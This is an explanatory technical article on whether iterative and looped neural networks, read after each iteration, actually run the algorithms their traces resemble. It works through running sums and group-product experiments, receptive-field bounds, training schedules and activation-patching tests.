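# Reading the step-by-step outputs of iterative neural networks: do they run the algorithms they resemble?

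## What does it mean to read a network's answer after each iteration?

An iterative neural network repeatedly applies one block of layers to its own output, using the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) each time. Most neural networks instead pass an input once through a fixed stack of layers and give an answer at the end. An iterative network can run its block ten times or a thousand, and a researcher can read an answer after any pass. These successive answers often look like a calculation in progress, with some parts settling early and others late, and they can resemble the steps of a known algorithm. In 2021, one such sequence suggested that a network adding up bits worked from the first bit to the last, as a simple hand-written loop would. Other sequences resemble dead-end filling, a maze algorithm that closes off dead ends until only the path is left. How strongly such a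 resemblance indicates that a network runs the algorithm depends on how the answers are produced, what the training rewarded, and how many different algorithms would produce the same sequence.

### Encoder, block and output layers

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, write an iterative network as

f(x; m) = h(r^m(p(x)))

Here x is the problem, such as a string of bits or a picture of a maze. The encoder p turns it into a hidden state, an array with many numbers for each position of the input. The block r takes a hidden state and returns another of the same shape, so it can be applied repeatedly, and r^m means m applications in a row, or m iterations. The output layers h convert the hidden state into an answer. In the basic version, p is one convolutional layer (a layer in which each position combines values from its near neighbours),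 r has four such layers and h has three. With ten iterations, the input therefore passes through 1 + 40 + 3 = 44 layers. For bit strings, h gives each position one score for 0 and one for 1, and the higher score determines the predicted bit.

The formula allows h to be applied after any iteration. To make a trace, a researcher applies the block once, applies h to the resulting hidden state and records the answer, then applies the block to that same hidden state and repeats the process. The recorded answers f(x; 1), f(x; 2), …, f(x; m) are the readouts. Each one is the answer the network would have given if stopped at that iteration. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, plotted their readouts as confidences, so a bit can stay near one half for several iterations before it moves to zero or one.

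The same procedure works when the block consists of transformer layers, which language models use and which let every position draw directly on distant positions. Researchers call such a network a looped transformer. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) describes looped transformers trained with six or eight iterations on walks through a graph. The trace runs from iteration 0, before the block has run, to iteration 16, well past the number used in training.

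An ordinary feed-forward network offers less to read. Each block has its own weights, so the third block may do a quite different job from the fourth, and there is nothing left to run after the last block. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) compares feed-forward and recurrent networks by effective depth, the number of layers an input passes through, counting repeats. Seven distinct layers have the same effective depth as four distinct layers plus a one-layer block that runs three times. Only the second network repeats the same operation, so it is the only one where it makes sense to ask whether each repetition carries out one more step of a procedure.

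Language models that write out their reasoning also leave a step-by-step record. As Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens*, each run of such a model yields one token (a word or part of one), and producing more text means appending that token to the input and running the model again. The model therefore uses its earlier written steps to produce later ones, whereas an iterative network does not use its readouts this way. Shapiro (2026) writes in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* that the loop replaces depth, not sequence. The text gets no longer from one iteration to the next, and only the hidden state carries results forward. If a researcher deleted every readout but the last, the final answer would be the same. A trace is a series of measurements that an observer takes from outside, and a poor measurement at iteration 3 need not mean that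 the hidden state was poor.

### Feeding the input in again

In the formula above, the problem enters only once, through p(x), and the hidden state can lose or distort information about the problem over hundreds of iterations. Bansal and colleagues therefore added "recall", which gives the block the original input alongside the hidden state at every iteration. An extra convolutional layer brings the combined array back to the usual shape. Looped transformers often add the input to the hidden state instead. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) gives the rule as H(t) = Block(H(t−1) + H(0)), where H(0) is the encoded input.

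Recall matters a great deal for long runs. Bansal and colleagues trained networks on 32-bit strings and tested them on 512-bit problems. Networks with both recall and a training method described below solved more than 97% of these problems in about 200 iterations, while networks without recall solved at most a handful. Recall also affects what we can infer from a trace. When the researchers replaced the hidden state of a maze network with recall with zeros after 50 iterations, by which point it had solved the maze, it solved the maze again from the input alone. So in such a network, a correct late readout may not depend on the early ones.

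### What the training grades

Training compares a network's output with the right answer, computes a penalty called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An iterative network can produce an output after each iteration, so its designers have to choose which outputs to include in the loss.

The simplest choice is to run a fixed number of iterations and grade only the last output, as Schwarzschild and colleagues did in 2021. Any order in their early readouts is interesting because training didn't reward it. The drawback is that h wasn't trained on early hidden states either.

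Progressive loss varies the stopping point. For each batch of problems, Bansal and colleagues draw a random number n between 0 and m − 1 and a second random number k between 1 and m − n. The network runs n iterations that do not count towards the weight adjustment, then k more that do, and the loss compares the answer after n + k iterations with the correct one. With m = 30, one batch might stop after 7 + 5 iterations and the next after 2 + 20. The total loss is

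(1 − α) × (loss after all m iterations) + α × (progressive loss)

with α = 1 for running sums, so that the full run drops out, and α = 0.01 for mazes. The aim is to stop the network from learning behaviour specific to, say, iteration five, and to favour an operation that improves a partial solution whenever it is applied. A side effect is that any iteration up to m may turn out to be the graded one, so h does get practice on early states.

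Deep supervision computes a loss on the network's answer at every stage. In the version that *Reshape and Recur* (2026) defines, the same output layers produce an answer after each repetition, and the loss is averaged over all the answers. Puzzle-solving networks commonly group several iterations into one stage. As *Random Recursive Models* (2026) describes, the hidden state passes from one stage to the next, each stage ends with its own loss, and the gradients (the values training uses to decide how to change each weight) stop at the boundary between stages. Stopping them there saves computation. According to *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), sending every stage's loss back through all earlier stages would make the computation grow with the square of the number of stages.

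These choices affect the trace. *Form Follows Function* (2026) argues that deep supervision rewards a network for being right early, which grading only the final answer does not, and that the pressure to look correct early may push the network towards greedy guessing in Sudoku and mazes. If a deeply supervised network shows a nearly complete solution after one stage, that may be partly because it was trained to produce one.

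Deep supervision in this sense trains every stage to produce the same final answer. Shapiro used a stricter scheme in which each iteration has its own target. If Ben passes to Max, Max to Eve and Eve to Kai, and the network is asked who comes three steps after Ben, it must output Max after one iteration, Eve after two and Kai after three. A stepwise trace is therefore unsurprising in a network trained this way.

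### Probes, the logit lens and patching

Researchers in this area also often use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some quantity from a network's hidden state. High accuracy means that the hidden state contains the information, but, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it does not establish that the network uses that information.

The logit lens applies a network's own output layer to an intermediate hidden state, which gives the prediction the network would make if computation ended there. It requires no extra training, but it assumes that the intermediate state is in the format the output layer was trained on.

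Activation patching replaces part of the hidden state in one run with the corresponding part from a run on a different input, and records the effect on the output. If the output changes, that is causal evidence that the replaced part carries information about a difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the result holds only for the kinds of input the experiment compared.

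A readout is similar to the logit lens. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), a study of an iterative language model, distinguishes the logit lens, which uses only the last layer, from a "coda lens", which runs the model's whole output section, including two transformer blocks. Applying all of h corresponds to the coda lens. Because the coda lens is a more powerful decoder, h itself may do some of the computation that appears in a readout.

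### Running sums, worked twice

The standard small example is the running sum modulo two. For each position in a bit string, the answer is 1 if the number of ones up to and including that position is odd, and 0 if it is even. Schwarzschild and colleagues illustrate the task with a string that begins 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 1, so the answer begins 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 0.

A sequential loop keeps one running sum and reads one bit at a time. It flips the sum when the bit is 1 and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

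| Step | New bit | Sum before | Answer so far | Positions settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 1 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 1 1 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 1 1 0 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 1 1 0 0 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 7 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 | 8 |

Hillis and Steele (1986), in *Data Parallel Algorithms*, describe a parallel scan that computes the eighth sum without waiting for the seventh, even though the eighth includes it. The scan gives each position its own processor. In the first round, every position adds, modulo two, the value one place to its left. In the next round it adds the value two places to its left, then four, and so on, doubling the distance each round. All positions act at once on the values from the previous round, and a position with nothing that far to its left keeps its value.

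| Round | Distance | Values after the round | Positions guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 | 8 |

The last position shows why this works. It starts with bit 8 alone, then holds the sum of bits 7 and 8 after one round, bits 5 to 8 after two, and all eight bits after three. After round j, each position holds the sum of up to 2^j bits ending with its own, so the first 2^j positions are certain to be finished. For eight bits, this method takes 7 + 6 + 4 = 17 additions, while the loop takes 7 once it has its first bit.

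The loop and the scan both settle the string from left to right, so an observer who checked only the order in which positions become final could not tell them apart. They differ in how fast the settled stretch grows. Its right-hand edge, the frontier, advances by a constant amount with each step of the loop, but doubles its distance from the start with each round of the scan. A 512-bit string therefore takes 512 steps with the loop and 9 rounds with the scan.

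Measuring the frontier takes care because a bit has only two values and is often right by chance. After round 1 of the scan, positions 6 and 7 match the answer, but round 2 makes both wrong and round 3 corrects them. Testing one short string is also not enough to distinguish the loop from the scan. One iteration of a network contains several layers and might carry out three steps of the loop. The frontier would then be at 3, 6 and 8 after successive iterations, compared with 2, 4 and 8 for the scan, so both would finish eight bits in three iterations. At 64 bits, the loop would need 22 iterations at three steps per iteration, while the scan would need 6.

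Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, turn this into a test for looped transformers. For each position in a string, they find the first iteration after which the readout never changes. They take the latest of these iterations and repeat the measurement on strings of different lengths. They treat growth proportional to string length as a sign of serial computation, and logarithmic growth as a sign of a parallel scan. If the number stays the same as strings get longer, the network is doing neither.

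## Did the first network to be examined really add up bits from left to right?

In their 2021 experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an iterative network trained on short problems could solve longer ones by running for more iterations. The simplest of their three tasks was computing running sums modulo two; the others were mazes and chess puzzles. To see how a trained network arrived at its sums, they plotted its readouts for a 40-bit string, and the left-to-right interpretation is based on that plot. Judging the network's method from the plot requires knowing how fast information can move along a string inside the network, because that speed limits what any trace could look like.

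### Training on 32 bits, testing on 40 and 44

The researchers trained on 10,000 random 32-bit strings, out of 4.3 billion possible, and tested mainly on strings of 40 and 44 bits. Their network has the encoder, block and output layers described above. Every filter is three entries wide, so each layer computes a position's new values from the old values at that position and its two immediate neighbours. The hidden state holds 120 numbers for each position.

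Each network ran its own fixed number of iterations in training, between 9 and 16. Because training was unstable, the researchers kept only networks that solved every training string. For comparison, they trained feed-forward networks of the same depths.

When the iterative networks ran for the same number of iterations in testing as in training, they did only somewhat better than the feed-forward ones. The table gives the share of 40-bit strings each solved.

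| Layers | Iterations | Iterative network | Feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 25.0% | 22.2% |
| 44 | 10 | 31.0% | 24.8% |
| 48 | 11 | 35.2% | 22.8% |

The gap became large when the iterative networks ran for longer. Networks trained with 10 iterations solved more than 90% of the harder test strings when given a few more. (For each string, the researchers took the readout from the iteration at which the network was most confident.) Feed-forward networks can't run for longer, so the researchers built deeper ones, with 132, 264 and 528 layers. All of these fitted the 32-bit training strings well, but the best results, neither of them from the deepest network, were 53% on 40-bit strings and 27% on 44-bit strings.

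These scores are evidence about the network's method even without a trace. Training did not include the eleventh and twelfth iterations, yet they still advanced the calculation. The block must therefore perform an operation that remains useful when repeated, which merely fitting 32-bit strings in ten passes would not require. The scores don't show what that operation is.

### One string over eleven iterations

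The plot shows a network that was trained with 10 iterations on 32-bit strings and then run for 11 iterations on a 40-bit string. Each iteration has its own column, with the first position at the top, and the shading shows the network's confidence that each bit is a 1. The input is on the far left and the correct answer is on the far right.

Schwarzschild and colleagues observed that the network's readouts get closer to the answer with each iteration, and that the earlier bits settle before the later ones, with the last bits settling only in the final iteration. They called this "remarkably similar to a naive algorithm" that computes the sums in order from the first position to the last, which is the sequential loop of the previous section. They claimed only a similarity, and wrote in their discussion that they had no definitive answer to whether learned models can behave like classical algorithms.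 In their conclusion, they named a different method, the reduction tree, as the classical one for running sums. It adds neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on.

The plot shows a single example, which the researchers describe as representative. An appendix has plots for four more 40-bit strings, each run for 13 iterations. The researchers don't report when each bit settles on average over many strings, so a reader has to judge the pattern by eye from five plots.

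The loop's steps also don't match the network's iterations one to one. The loop needs 40 steps for 40 bits, but the network took only 11 iterations. If the network ran the loop, it would have to handle between three and four bits per iteration, or about one per layer. The output layers read the hidden state only after every fourth layer, so the plot couldn't show single steps of the loop even if the network took them.

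### How far information can travel in m iterations

The width of the filters affects the order in which bits can settle. The 2021 paper doesn't state this, but it follows from the published layer sizes.

In one layer, information moves by at most one position in each direction. After m iterations, the input has passed through one encoder layer, 4m block layers and three output layers. The readout at any position can therefore depend only on input bits within

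1 + 4m + 3 = 4m + 4

positions of it. This is the receptive field. The connections that carry values past some of the layers unchanged don't extend it, because they keep each value at its own position.

The running sum at position i includes the first bit, which lies i − 1 positions to the left. For the first bit to be within reach, i − 1 must be no more than 4m + 4, which gives

m ≥ (i − 5) / 4

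For bit 40 this is 35/4 = 8.75, so the first bit comes within reach at iteration 9.

Before that iteration, the network can do no better than chance at position 40. Flipping the first bit of any 40-bit string reverses the correct answer at every position, because every running sum includes that bit. But after 8 iterations, the readout at position 40 depends only on bits 4 to 40, so it is the same for both strings and right for exactly one of them. All possible strings can be paired this way, so the network's accuracy over all of them is exactly 50%, whatever its weights and even though it can use 37 of the 40 bits.

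The same argument gives a limit for every position. Before the block runs, only the first 5 positions can beat chance. After one iteration the first 9 can, and each further iteration adds four more. So in any correct network of this design, the furthest position the frontier can have reached moves from left to right at four positions per iteration. The network in the plot finished at iteration 11, two iterations after bit 40 could first have beaten chance.

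So the late arrival of the last bits, which is half of what makes the plot look like a loop, is not evidence for a loop. A network of this design that found running sums by a different method could not compute the last bits before iteration 9 either.

### What the network could have done differently

The bound limits only how early a bit can settle. A network could leave all 40 bits undecided until iteration 9 and then produce them together, and training wouldn't have penalized this because the loss depended only on the last iteration. The plot therefore shows one thing that the filters don't guarantee, which is that the early bits settled before the late ones.

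Besides the pictures, the 2021 paper has an accuracy test that supports this. The researchers trained networks on 44-bit strings with 10 iterations, the smallest number that lets the first bit reach position 44. On 16-bit strings, for which the minimum is 3 iterations, the readout from these networks was right for every test string after only 4. In these networks, too, a position near the start had its answer almost as soon as the necessary bits could reach it.

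A network could also compute running sums from right to left by first finding the total of the whole string at its right-hand end, then moving left and subtracting one bit at a time. The last bit would settle first. For 32 bits, though, information would have to travel 31 positions to the right and another 31 back, which takes 62 layers. A network with 10 iterations has only 44, so the training budget ruled this method out. We would therefore expect the left-to-right order in the plot from nearly any method that fits into ten passes through local filters.

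### What the authors wrote about the receptive field

Schwarzschild and colleagues did discuss the receptive field, in two places, and came close to this point.

In the main text, they considered whether their iterative networks improved with extra iterations only because each position could then draw on more of the string. They rejected this explanation because a feed-forward network with 68 layers has the same receptive field as an iterative network after 16 iterations but does much worse. Their reasoning is correct and compatible with the bound, since a wide enough receptive field is necessary for a right answer but not sufficient.

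In an appendix, they reported an experiment with dilated filters, which read spaced-out positions instead of immediate neighbours, so each layer covers more of the string. With these filters, networks could fit N-bit training strings with fewer than N layers, which ordinary filters don't allow. The researchers took this to suggest that the receptive field influences which algorithm a network learns. They reasoned that the final sum needs information from the whole string, so it makes sense that networks with ordinary filters need iterations in proportion to its length. They left it to future work to find out whether another design could learn a method whose number of iterations grows with the square root of the length, or with its logarithm, as in the parallel scan.

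That passage explains how the number of iterations grows with the length of the string. The same reasoning explains much of the order in which the bits settle, but the appendix doesn't apply it to the plot. Schwarzschild's doctoral dissertation, *Deep Thinking Systems* (2023), which includes the 2021 work, repeats both the comparison with the naive algorithm and the receptive-field passage, again without connecting them.

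The number of steps typically grows in proportion to input length in systems where information moves only between neighbours, whatever they compute. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a neural cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update themselves with the same small network, that multiplies whole numbers. It has 321 parameters. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, it multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without error, taking 67 steps for 64 bits, 519 for 512 and 4,106 for 4,096. Multiplication is very different from adding up bits modulo two, but here too the number of steps is nearly equal to the number of bits. Such growth is therefore weak evidence for a sequential algorithm when the network is local. It is more informative in networks with attention, where any position can draw on any other in a single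 layer.

### 512 bits, and slower than the filters allow

The 2021 networks ran close to the limit set by their filters, so it is hard to separate the effect of the filters from that of what the networks learned. The 2022 networks of Bansal and colleagues ran further from their limit. They trained with up to 30 iterations, and the best needed about 200 for 512-bit strings.

Recall adds one convolutional layer to each iteration. If its filters are also three wide, information can move five positions per iteration, and the first bit can reach position 512 by iteration 102. If that layer doesn't mix neighbouring positions, the first bit can get there by iteration 127. In either case, the networks were much slower than the filters allow.

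The researchers published the iteration at which average accuracy peaked for 48-bit and 512-bit strings. Dividing string length by that iteration gives only a rough estimate of the frontier's speed, because accuracy may be nearly flat for many iterations before its peak.

| Network with recall | Peak iteration, 48 bits | Bits per iteration | Peak iteration, 512 bits | Bits per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
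| Progressive loss | 26 | 1.8 | 237 | 2.2 |
| Loss on last iteration only | 46 | 1.0 | 466 | 1.1 |
| Limit set by the filters | 9 | 5.3 | 102 | 5.0 |

In both kinds of network, the speed hardly changes even when the string becomes more than ten times as long. We would expect this if each iteration moved the frontier by a constant amount.

The speeds seem to result from the training schedule. A network graded only at iteration 30 on 32-bit strings has to cover at least 32/30, or about 1.07, bits per iteration, and the networks trained that way covered 1.0 to 1.1. Progressive loss, with its random stopping point, rewards finishing early, and the networks trained with it ran about twice as fast. The 2021 network also fits this pattern. It had 10 iterations for 32 bits, which requires 3.2 bits per iteration, and it covered 40 bits in 11 iterations, or 3.6 per iteration. Bansal and colleagues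 similarly explain the difference between their two kinds of network by noting that the slower kind had learned specifically to solve 32-bit problems in 30 iterations. If this is right, the number of bits per iteration depends more on the deadline in training than on the size of a natural step in the algorithm.

Penalizing running time more directly reduced accuracy. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers gave later iterations a larger weight in the loss, and the resulting networks solved only about 72% of the 512-bit strings.

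The slower speed matters for the left-to-right reading because it gives the network time to settle the bits in another order. Information can move up to five positions per iteration, so it could cross a 512-bit string more than twice in 237 iterations and more than four times in 466, which is enough to reach the right-hand end and come back. If such a network still settled its bits strictly from left to right, at two bits per iteration, the order would be much stronger evidence about the learned method than it is in the 2021 plot. But Bansal and colleagues published accuracy curves for these runs and no trace. The curves show how many iterations a whole string takes, and the constant speed fits a steadily advancing frontier, but they don't show which bits settled first.

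### Flipping a bit after the answer is complete

Bansal and colleagues also ran an experiment that gives more direct evidence about the networks' method, because it intervenes in the calculation. They let networks solve 48-bit strings and, after 50 iterations, flipped one bit of the input. Through recall, the block then received the altered string along with a hidden state that represented the answer to the old one. They counted how many iterations the network took after the flip to reach the correct answer for the new string.

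The networks recovered, and the recovery time fell linearly with the flipped bit's distance from the start of the input. The researchers' explanation is that later bits affect fewer output bits. Flipping bit 10 reverses the answers at positions 10 to 48, whereas flipping bit 45 reverses only the last four.

This result needs some caution. *[Re] End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, a replication of the 2022 paper, obtained identical results in every experiment except the perturbation tests, which include the bit flips. The original code for those tests wasn't available, so the replicators had to write their own.

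Taken at face value, the linear fall shows that the network kept the part of its answer to the left of the flip. If it had started again from the first bit, recovery would have taken equally long wherever the flip was. The fall also fits a correction that starts at the flipped bit and moves right at a steady speed. Part of this is again unavoidable, because the effect of the flip can't reach position 48 faster than the filters carry it. So the direction of travel only modestly supports the left-to-right reading.

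The networks' recovery is evidence against the plain loop. A plain loop moves on to bit 11 after handling bit 10 and doesn't come back, so if someone changes bit 10 after the loop has finished, the answer stays wrong. A network that repairs its answer must still be checking positions it has already handled.

A slightly different procedure has no such difficulty. Suppose that every position, at every step, adds its own input bit to the value that its left-hand neighbour held a moment ago:

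new value at i = old value at i − 1 + input bit i (modulo 2)

The first position has no left-hand neighbour, so it copies its input bit. All positions update at once. Here is the procedure on the string 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 from the previous section, with every position starting at zero.

| Step | Values after the step | Positions guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 | 2 |
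| 3 | 1 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 1 | 7 |
| 8 | 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 | 8 |

The stretch of positions guaranteed to be correct grows by one per step, exactly as in the loop. The first position is correct after one step, which makes the second correct after two, and so on. Unlike the loop, which does nothing to the right of that stretch, this procedure keeps producing values there that are often wrong.

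If we now flip bit 6 of the finished string, the input becomes 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 and the correct answer changes from 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 to 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1. The next three steps correct positions 6, 7 and 8 in turn. A flip at bit 2 would have taken seven steps to repair. Recovery time falls by one step for each position further right the flip occurs, the linear pattern that Bansal and colleagues report.

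Nobody has shown that their networks use this rule, and other local rules would behave in much the same way. But it fits the steady speed, the recovery and the linear fall, while the loop fits only the steady speed. It also changes the answer to the question about adding from left to right, because under such a rule the network works on every position at once, even though the answers become final from left to right, each depending on the one before. The 2021 trace fits this as well as it fits a single running sum that moves down the string. Readouts ahead of the frontier could in principle help to tell the two apart, since the local rule makes them flicker. However, the 2021 network's output layers were never trained on early hidden states, so any flicker there would be hard to interpret.

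### Reaching the same answer from any starting point

The local rule also reaches the right answer whatever values it starts from, because the correct values spread from the left-hand end and overwrite everything else. The flip experiment is one instance of this, with the old answer as the starting point. Bansal and colleagues tried other starting points by adding random noise to the hidden state after the first iteration or replacing it with zeros, and networks with recall still solved the running sums.

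Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, studied this property, which they call path independence, in networks also trained on 32-bit strings. To measure it, they run a network on one string until its hidden state stops changing. Then they run it on the same string again, but start it from the final state it reached on a different string. They compare the final states of the two runs by the cosine of the angle between them, where a score of 1 means that they point in the same direction.

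Networks with high scores did better on problems harder than those in training, provided they ran for enough iterations. To test whether path independence helped cause this, the researchers changed the training. Starting the networks from random noise, or running them for a random number of iterations, made them more path independent and improved their results on running sums. Penalizing path independence made the results worse.

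These findings make the recovery from a flipped bit less surprising, since an outdated answer is just another starting point. They also narrow down the possible methods, because a procedure that relies on a marker of its progress, as the loop does, would go wrong if it started with a marker left over from another string. However, path independence does not determine the order in which the bits settle.

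Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, built the property into the network. They limited the weights so that each application of the block multiplies the distance between any two hidden states by at most a fixed factor below 1. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, the hidden state then converges to a single fixed point for each input, wherever it starts. They chose a factor only just below 1 because the filters are local and information from distant positions needs many iterations to arrive. With a factor of one half, for example, an influence that needs eight iterations to cross the string would shrink at least 256-fold, and the hidden state would almost stop changing before the first bit noticeably affected the last sum.

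## Do networks still go in order when every position can see the whole input?

The convolutional networks in the previous section could pass information only a few positions along the string per iteration, so they could only produce the last answers late. A looped transformer doesn't have that limit, because attention lets every position see the whole input. If it still settles its answers from left to right at a steady pace, limited reach can't be the reason.

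Zhang and colleagues trained about 170 small looped transformers. The repeated block usually has two layers and receives the input again at every iteration. The training strings had up to 32 elements. In the main experiments, the loss was computed only from the answers after the last iteration, so it did not reward getting any position right early.

Most of these networks had no position markers. Without markers, an attention layer can distinguish the order of its inputs only if it has a causal mask, which lets each position use only itself and the positions to its left. The networks without markers must therefore have had a causal mask. The mask hides nothing useful, because a running sum never depends on later bits. It also doesn't force a slow frontier, because the parallel scan works under the same restriction and finishes 32 positions in five rounds.

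### From running sums to running products

A running sum modulo two is the simplest case of a running product over a group. A group is a set of reversible operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as doing one operation from the set. For bits, the two operations are "flip" and "leave alone". For three cards, the six operations are the ways of rearranging them.

Suppose the cards start as A B C, *a* swaps the first two, and *b* swaps the last two. The input *a b a* produces B A C, then B C A, then C B A. The running product at each position is the total rearrangement so far. Order matters, since *b a* gives C A B while *a b* gives B C A.

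S₃ is the group of all rearrangements of three objects. S₄ and S₅ are the corresponding groups for four and five objects, with 24 and 120 rearrangements. A₅ consists of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that can be made with an even number of swaps. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares the hardest problems of this kind to following a program in which variables swap values.

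These groups are a better test than bits. A network can find a running sum modulo two by counting the ones in any order and checking whether the count is odd. Counting isn't enough when *a b* and *b a* differ. The loop still works, and so does the parallel scan, because a network can combine neighbouring stretches into single rearrangements and then combine those.

### Timing when each answer settles

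Zhang and colleagues distinguish serial from parallel methods using the convergence time, τ(n, i), the first iteration after which the readout at position i of an n-element string no longer changes. The largest value over all positions, τ_max(n), is the time the whole string takes to converge.

As the input grows from 8 to 64 positions, τ_max would stay constant for a shortcut that takes the same number of iterations at any length, rise from 3 to 6 for a scan, and rise linearly from 4 to 32 for a serial procedure that settles two positions per iteration. The slope in the serial case is 1/v, where v is the frontier speed.

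To calibrate the measure on a network whose order they already knew, the researchers trained one on running sums while revealing one bit per iteration, so the twentieth sum could not settle before iteration 20. τ_max rose by 1.00 iteration per additional bit, as it should. In networks that always ran 12 iterations, this slope was 0.39 to 0.41, close to the 12/32 = 0.375 needed to finish 32 bits in time. Networks whose number of iterations grew in proportion to the input length had slopes between 0.50 and 0.70.

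The calibration did not include a network known to run a parallel scan, so the measure has not been tested on real logarithmic growth. The measure also requires at least three lengths that the network solves. Where a network fails on long strings, the researchers measure the frontier speed at each length separately.

### A frontier that keeps to its deadline

On the group problems, the looped transformers learned a frontier that moves at constant speed. That speed depends on how many iterations the network had in training. If training gives a network T iterations for strings of length n, it must settle at least n/T positions per iteration to finish. Across 23 models covering an eightfold range of this demand, Zhang and colleagues found

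v ∝ (n/T)^0.98

with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent and an R² of 0.99. An exponent of 1 would mean exact proportionality. When the number of iterations equals the length of the string, the speed is exactly one position per iteration.

The schedules ranged from two iterations per element to one iteration for every four elements. According to the fit, a network with two iterations per element spends about two iterations on each element, rather than finishing halfway through. The previous section found the same pattern in convolutional networks, based on two rough estimates of speed. The networks here show it even though they could have moved information across the whole string at once.

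The relation is empirical. No theorem explains why training should settle on the slowest frontier that meets the deadline, and networks that compute running sums modulo two are an exception. Their frontier never moves slower than about 1 to 1.5 positions per iteration, even when the schedule would allow it. The deadline may matter less there because combining two bits is much easier than combining two rearrangements.

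The researchers used another schedule to test whether limiting the number of iterations would push the networks towards a scan. It had ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 3 iterations, give or take one, which is 8 for 32 elements. That is enough for the five rounds of a scan, but a serial frontier would have to advance four positions per iteration. The table shows the results for S₄, including those for networks trained under one schedule and then retrained under the other.

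| Training of the S₄ network | Speed needed for 32 elements | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| T = n | 1 | 1.0 |
| Logarithmic | 4 | 2.4 |
| T = n, then logarithmic | 4 | 2.4 |
| Logarithmic, then T = n | 1 | 1.2 |

The networks trained under the logarithmic schedule kept a linear frontier. The schedule required them to cover 16/7, or about 2.3, positions per iteration on strings of 16 and 4 on strings of 32, and they settled on 2.4. At that speed, eight iterations cover about 19 of 32 positions. So these networks learned a serial method that was too slow for their longest training strings, although a fast enough parallel method exists.

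The retrained networks changed speed without losing the ability to solve the problem. All four S₄ networks in each direction succeeded. All four A₅ networks that moved from T = n to the logarithmic schedule also succeeded, and their speed rose from 1.0 to 2.0. Only 8 of 22 A₅ networks trained from scratch under T = n learned the task. Apparently, the hard part of training is finding the serial procedure, and its speed is easy to adjust afterwards.

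If the frontier is real, positions that are still wrong after a training-length run should become correct with more iterations. On strings of a fixed length, running for more iterations than the network ever had in training did correct the late positions. This suggests stopping after n/v iterations, rounded up, where n is the string's length and v is the number of positions the frontier advances per iteration. At 2.4 positions per iteration, a string of 48 elements needs 20 iterations, while the logarithmic schedule would stop after 9. On an S₄ network with a tight training budget, this rule scored far higher at length 48 than the training schedule did, and it nearly matched the best result from trying every number of iterations. *Rotate the Loop* (2026) also reports that looped transformers improve on A₅ and S₅ products with extra iterations.

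Accuracy declines again when the network runs far past the iteration at which the frontier reaches the end, so a completed answer is not always stable. Randomizing the number of training iterations seems to affect this. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* compares two ways of training on binary addition. Networks that always trained with exactly n iterations scored 7.8 percentage points higher with the best iteration for each problem than with the prescribed one. When training drew the number of iterations at random from between n − 5 and n + 5, the gap fell to 1.3 points.

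### Damaging the state partway through

A readout shows only what the output layers decode. To test whether the frontier also marks where the network is computing, Zhang and colleagues used a form of activation patching. They replaced the hidden state at one position after one iteration, let the network run its remaining iterations, and recorded which final answers changed. They repeated this for many positions and iterations to map the damage, and call the resulting map a damage cone.

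In the two models the researchers tested for this, damage never spread to the left in any of 72 combinations of position and iteration. This is weak evidence, because the causal mask guarantees it. The effects to the right are more informative. When the researchers damaged a position, positions further right that the frontier had already passed kept their answers, while those it had yet to reach took on the error. In each model, the boundary between the two groups moved at the speed measured from the readouts. Two independent measurements therefore agree on where the frontier is, and the damage test doesn't rely on the output layers' ability to decode unfinished states.

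The same test can tell apart the plain loop and the local rule from the previous section, although the trace of a running sum could not. If someone corrupts a finished value, the local rule repairs it at the next step, but the loop leaves it wrong.

The researchers found both repair and lasting damage. On a scale from 0 for full repair to 1 for lasting damage, two S₄ networks and one S₅ network scored between 0.95 and 0.99 when the damage hit a position behind the frontier. An A₅ network trained with T = n scored 0.02. The researchers also took the finished part of the hidden state from a run on one string and inserted it into a run on another at iteration 16. An S₄ network kept the inserted answers at 97 to 100% of the positions, while the A₅ network returned to its own string's answers at 99%.

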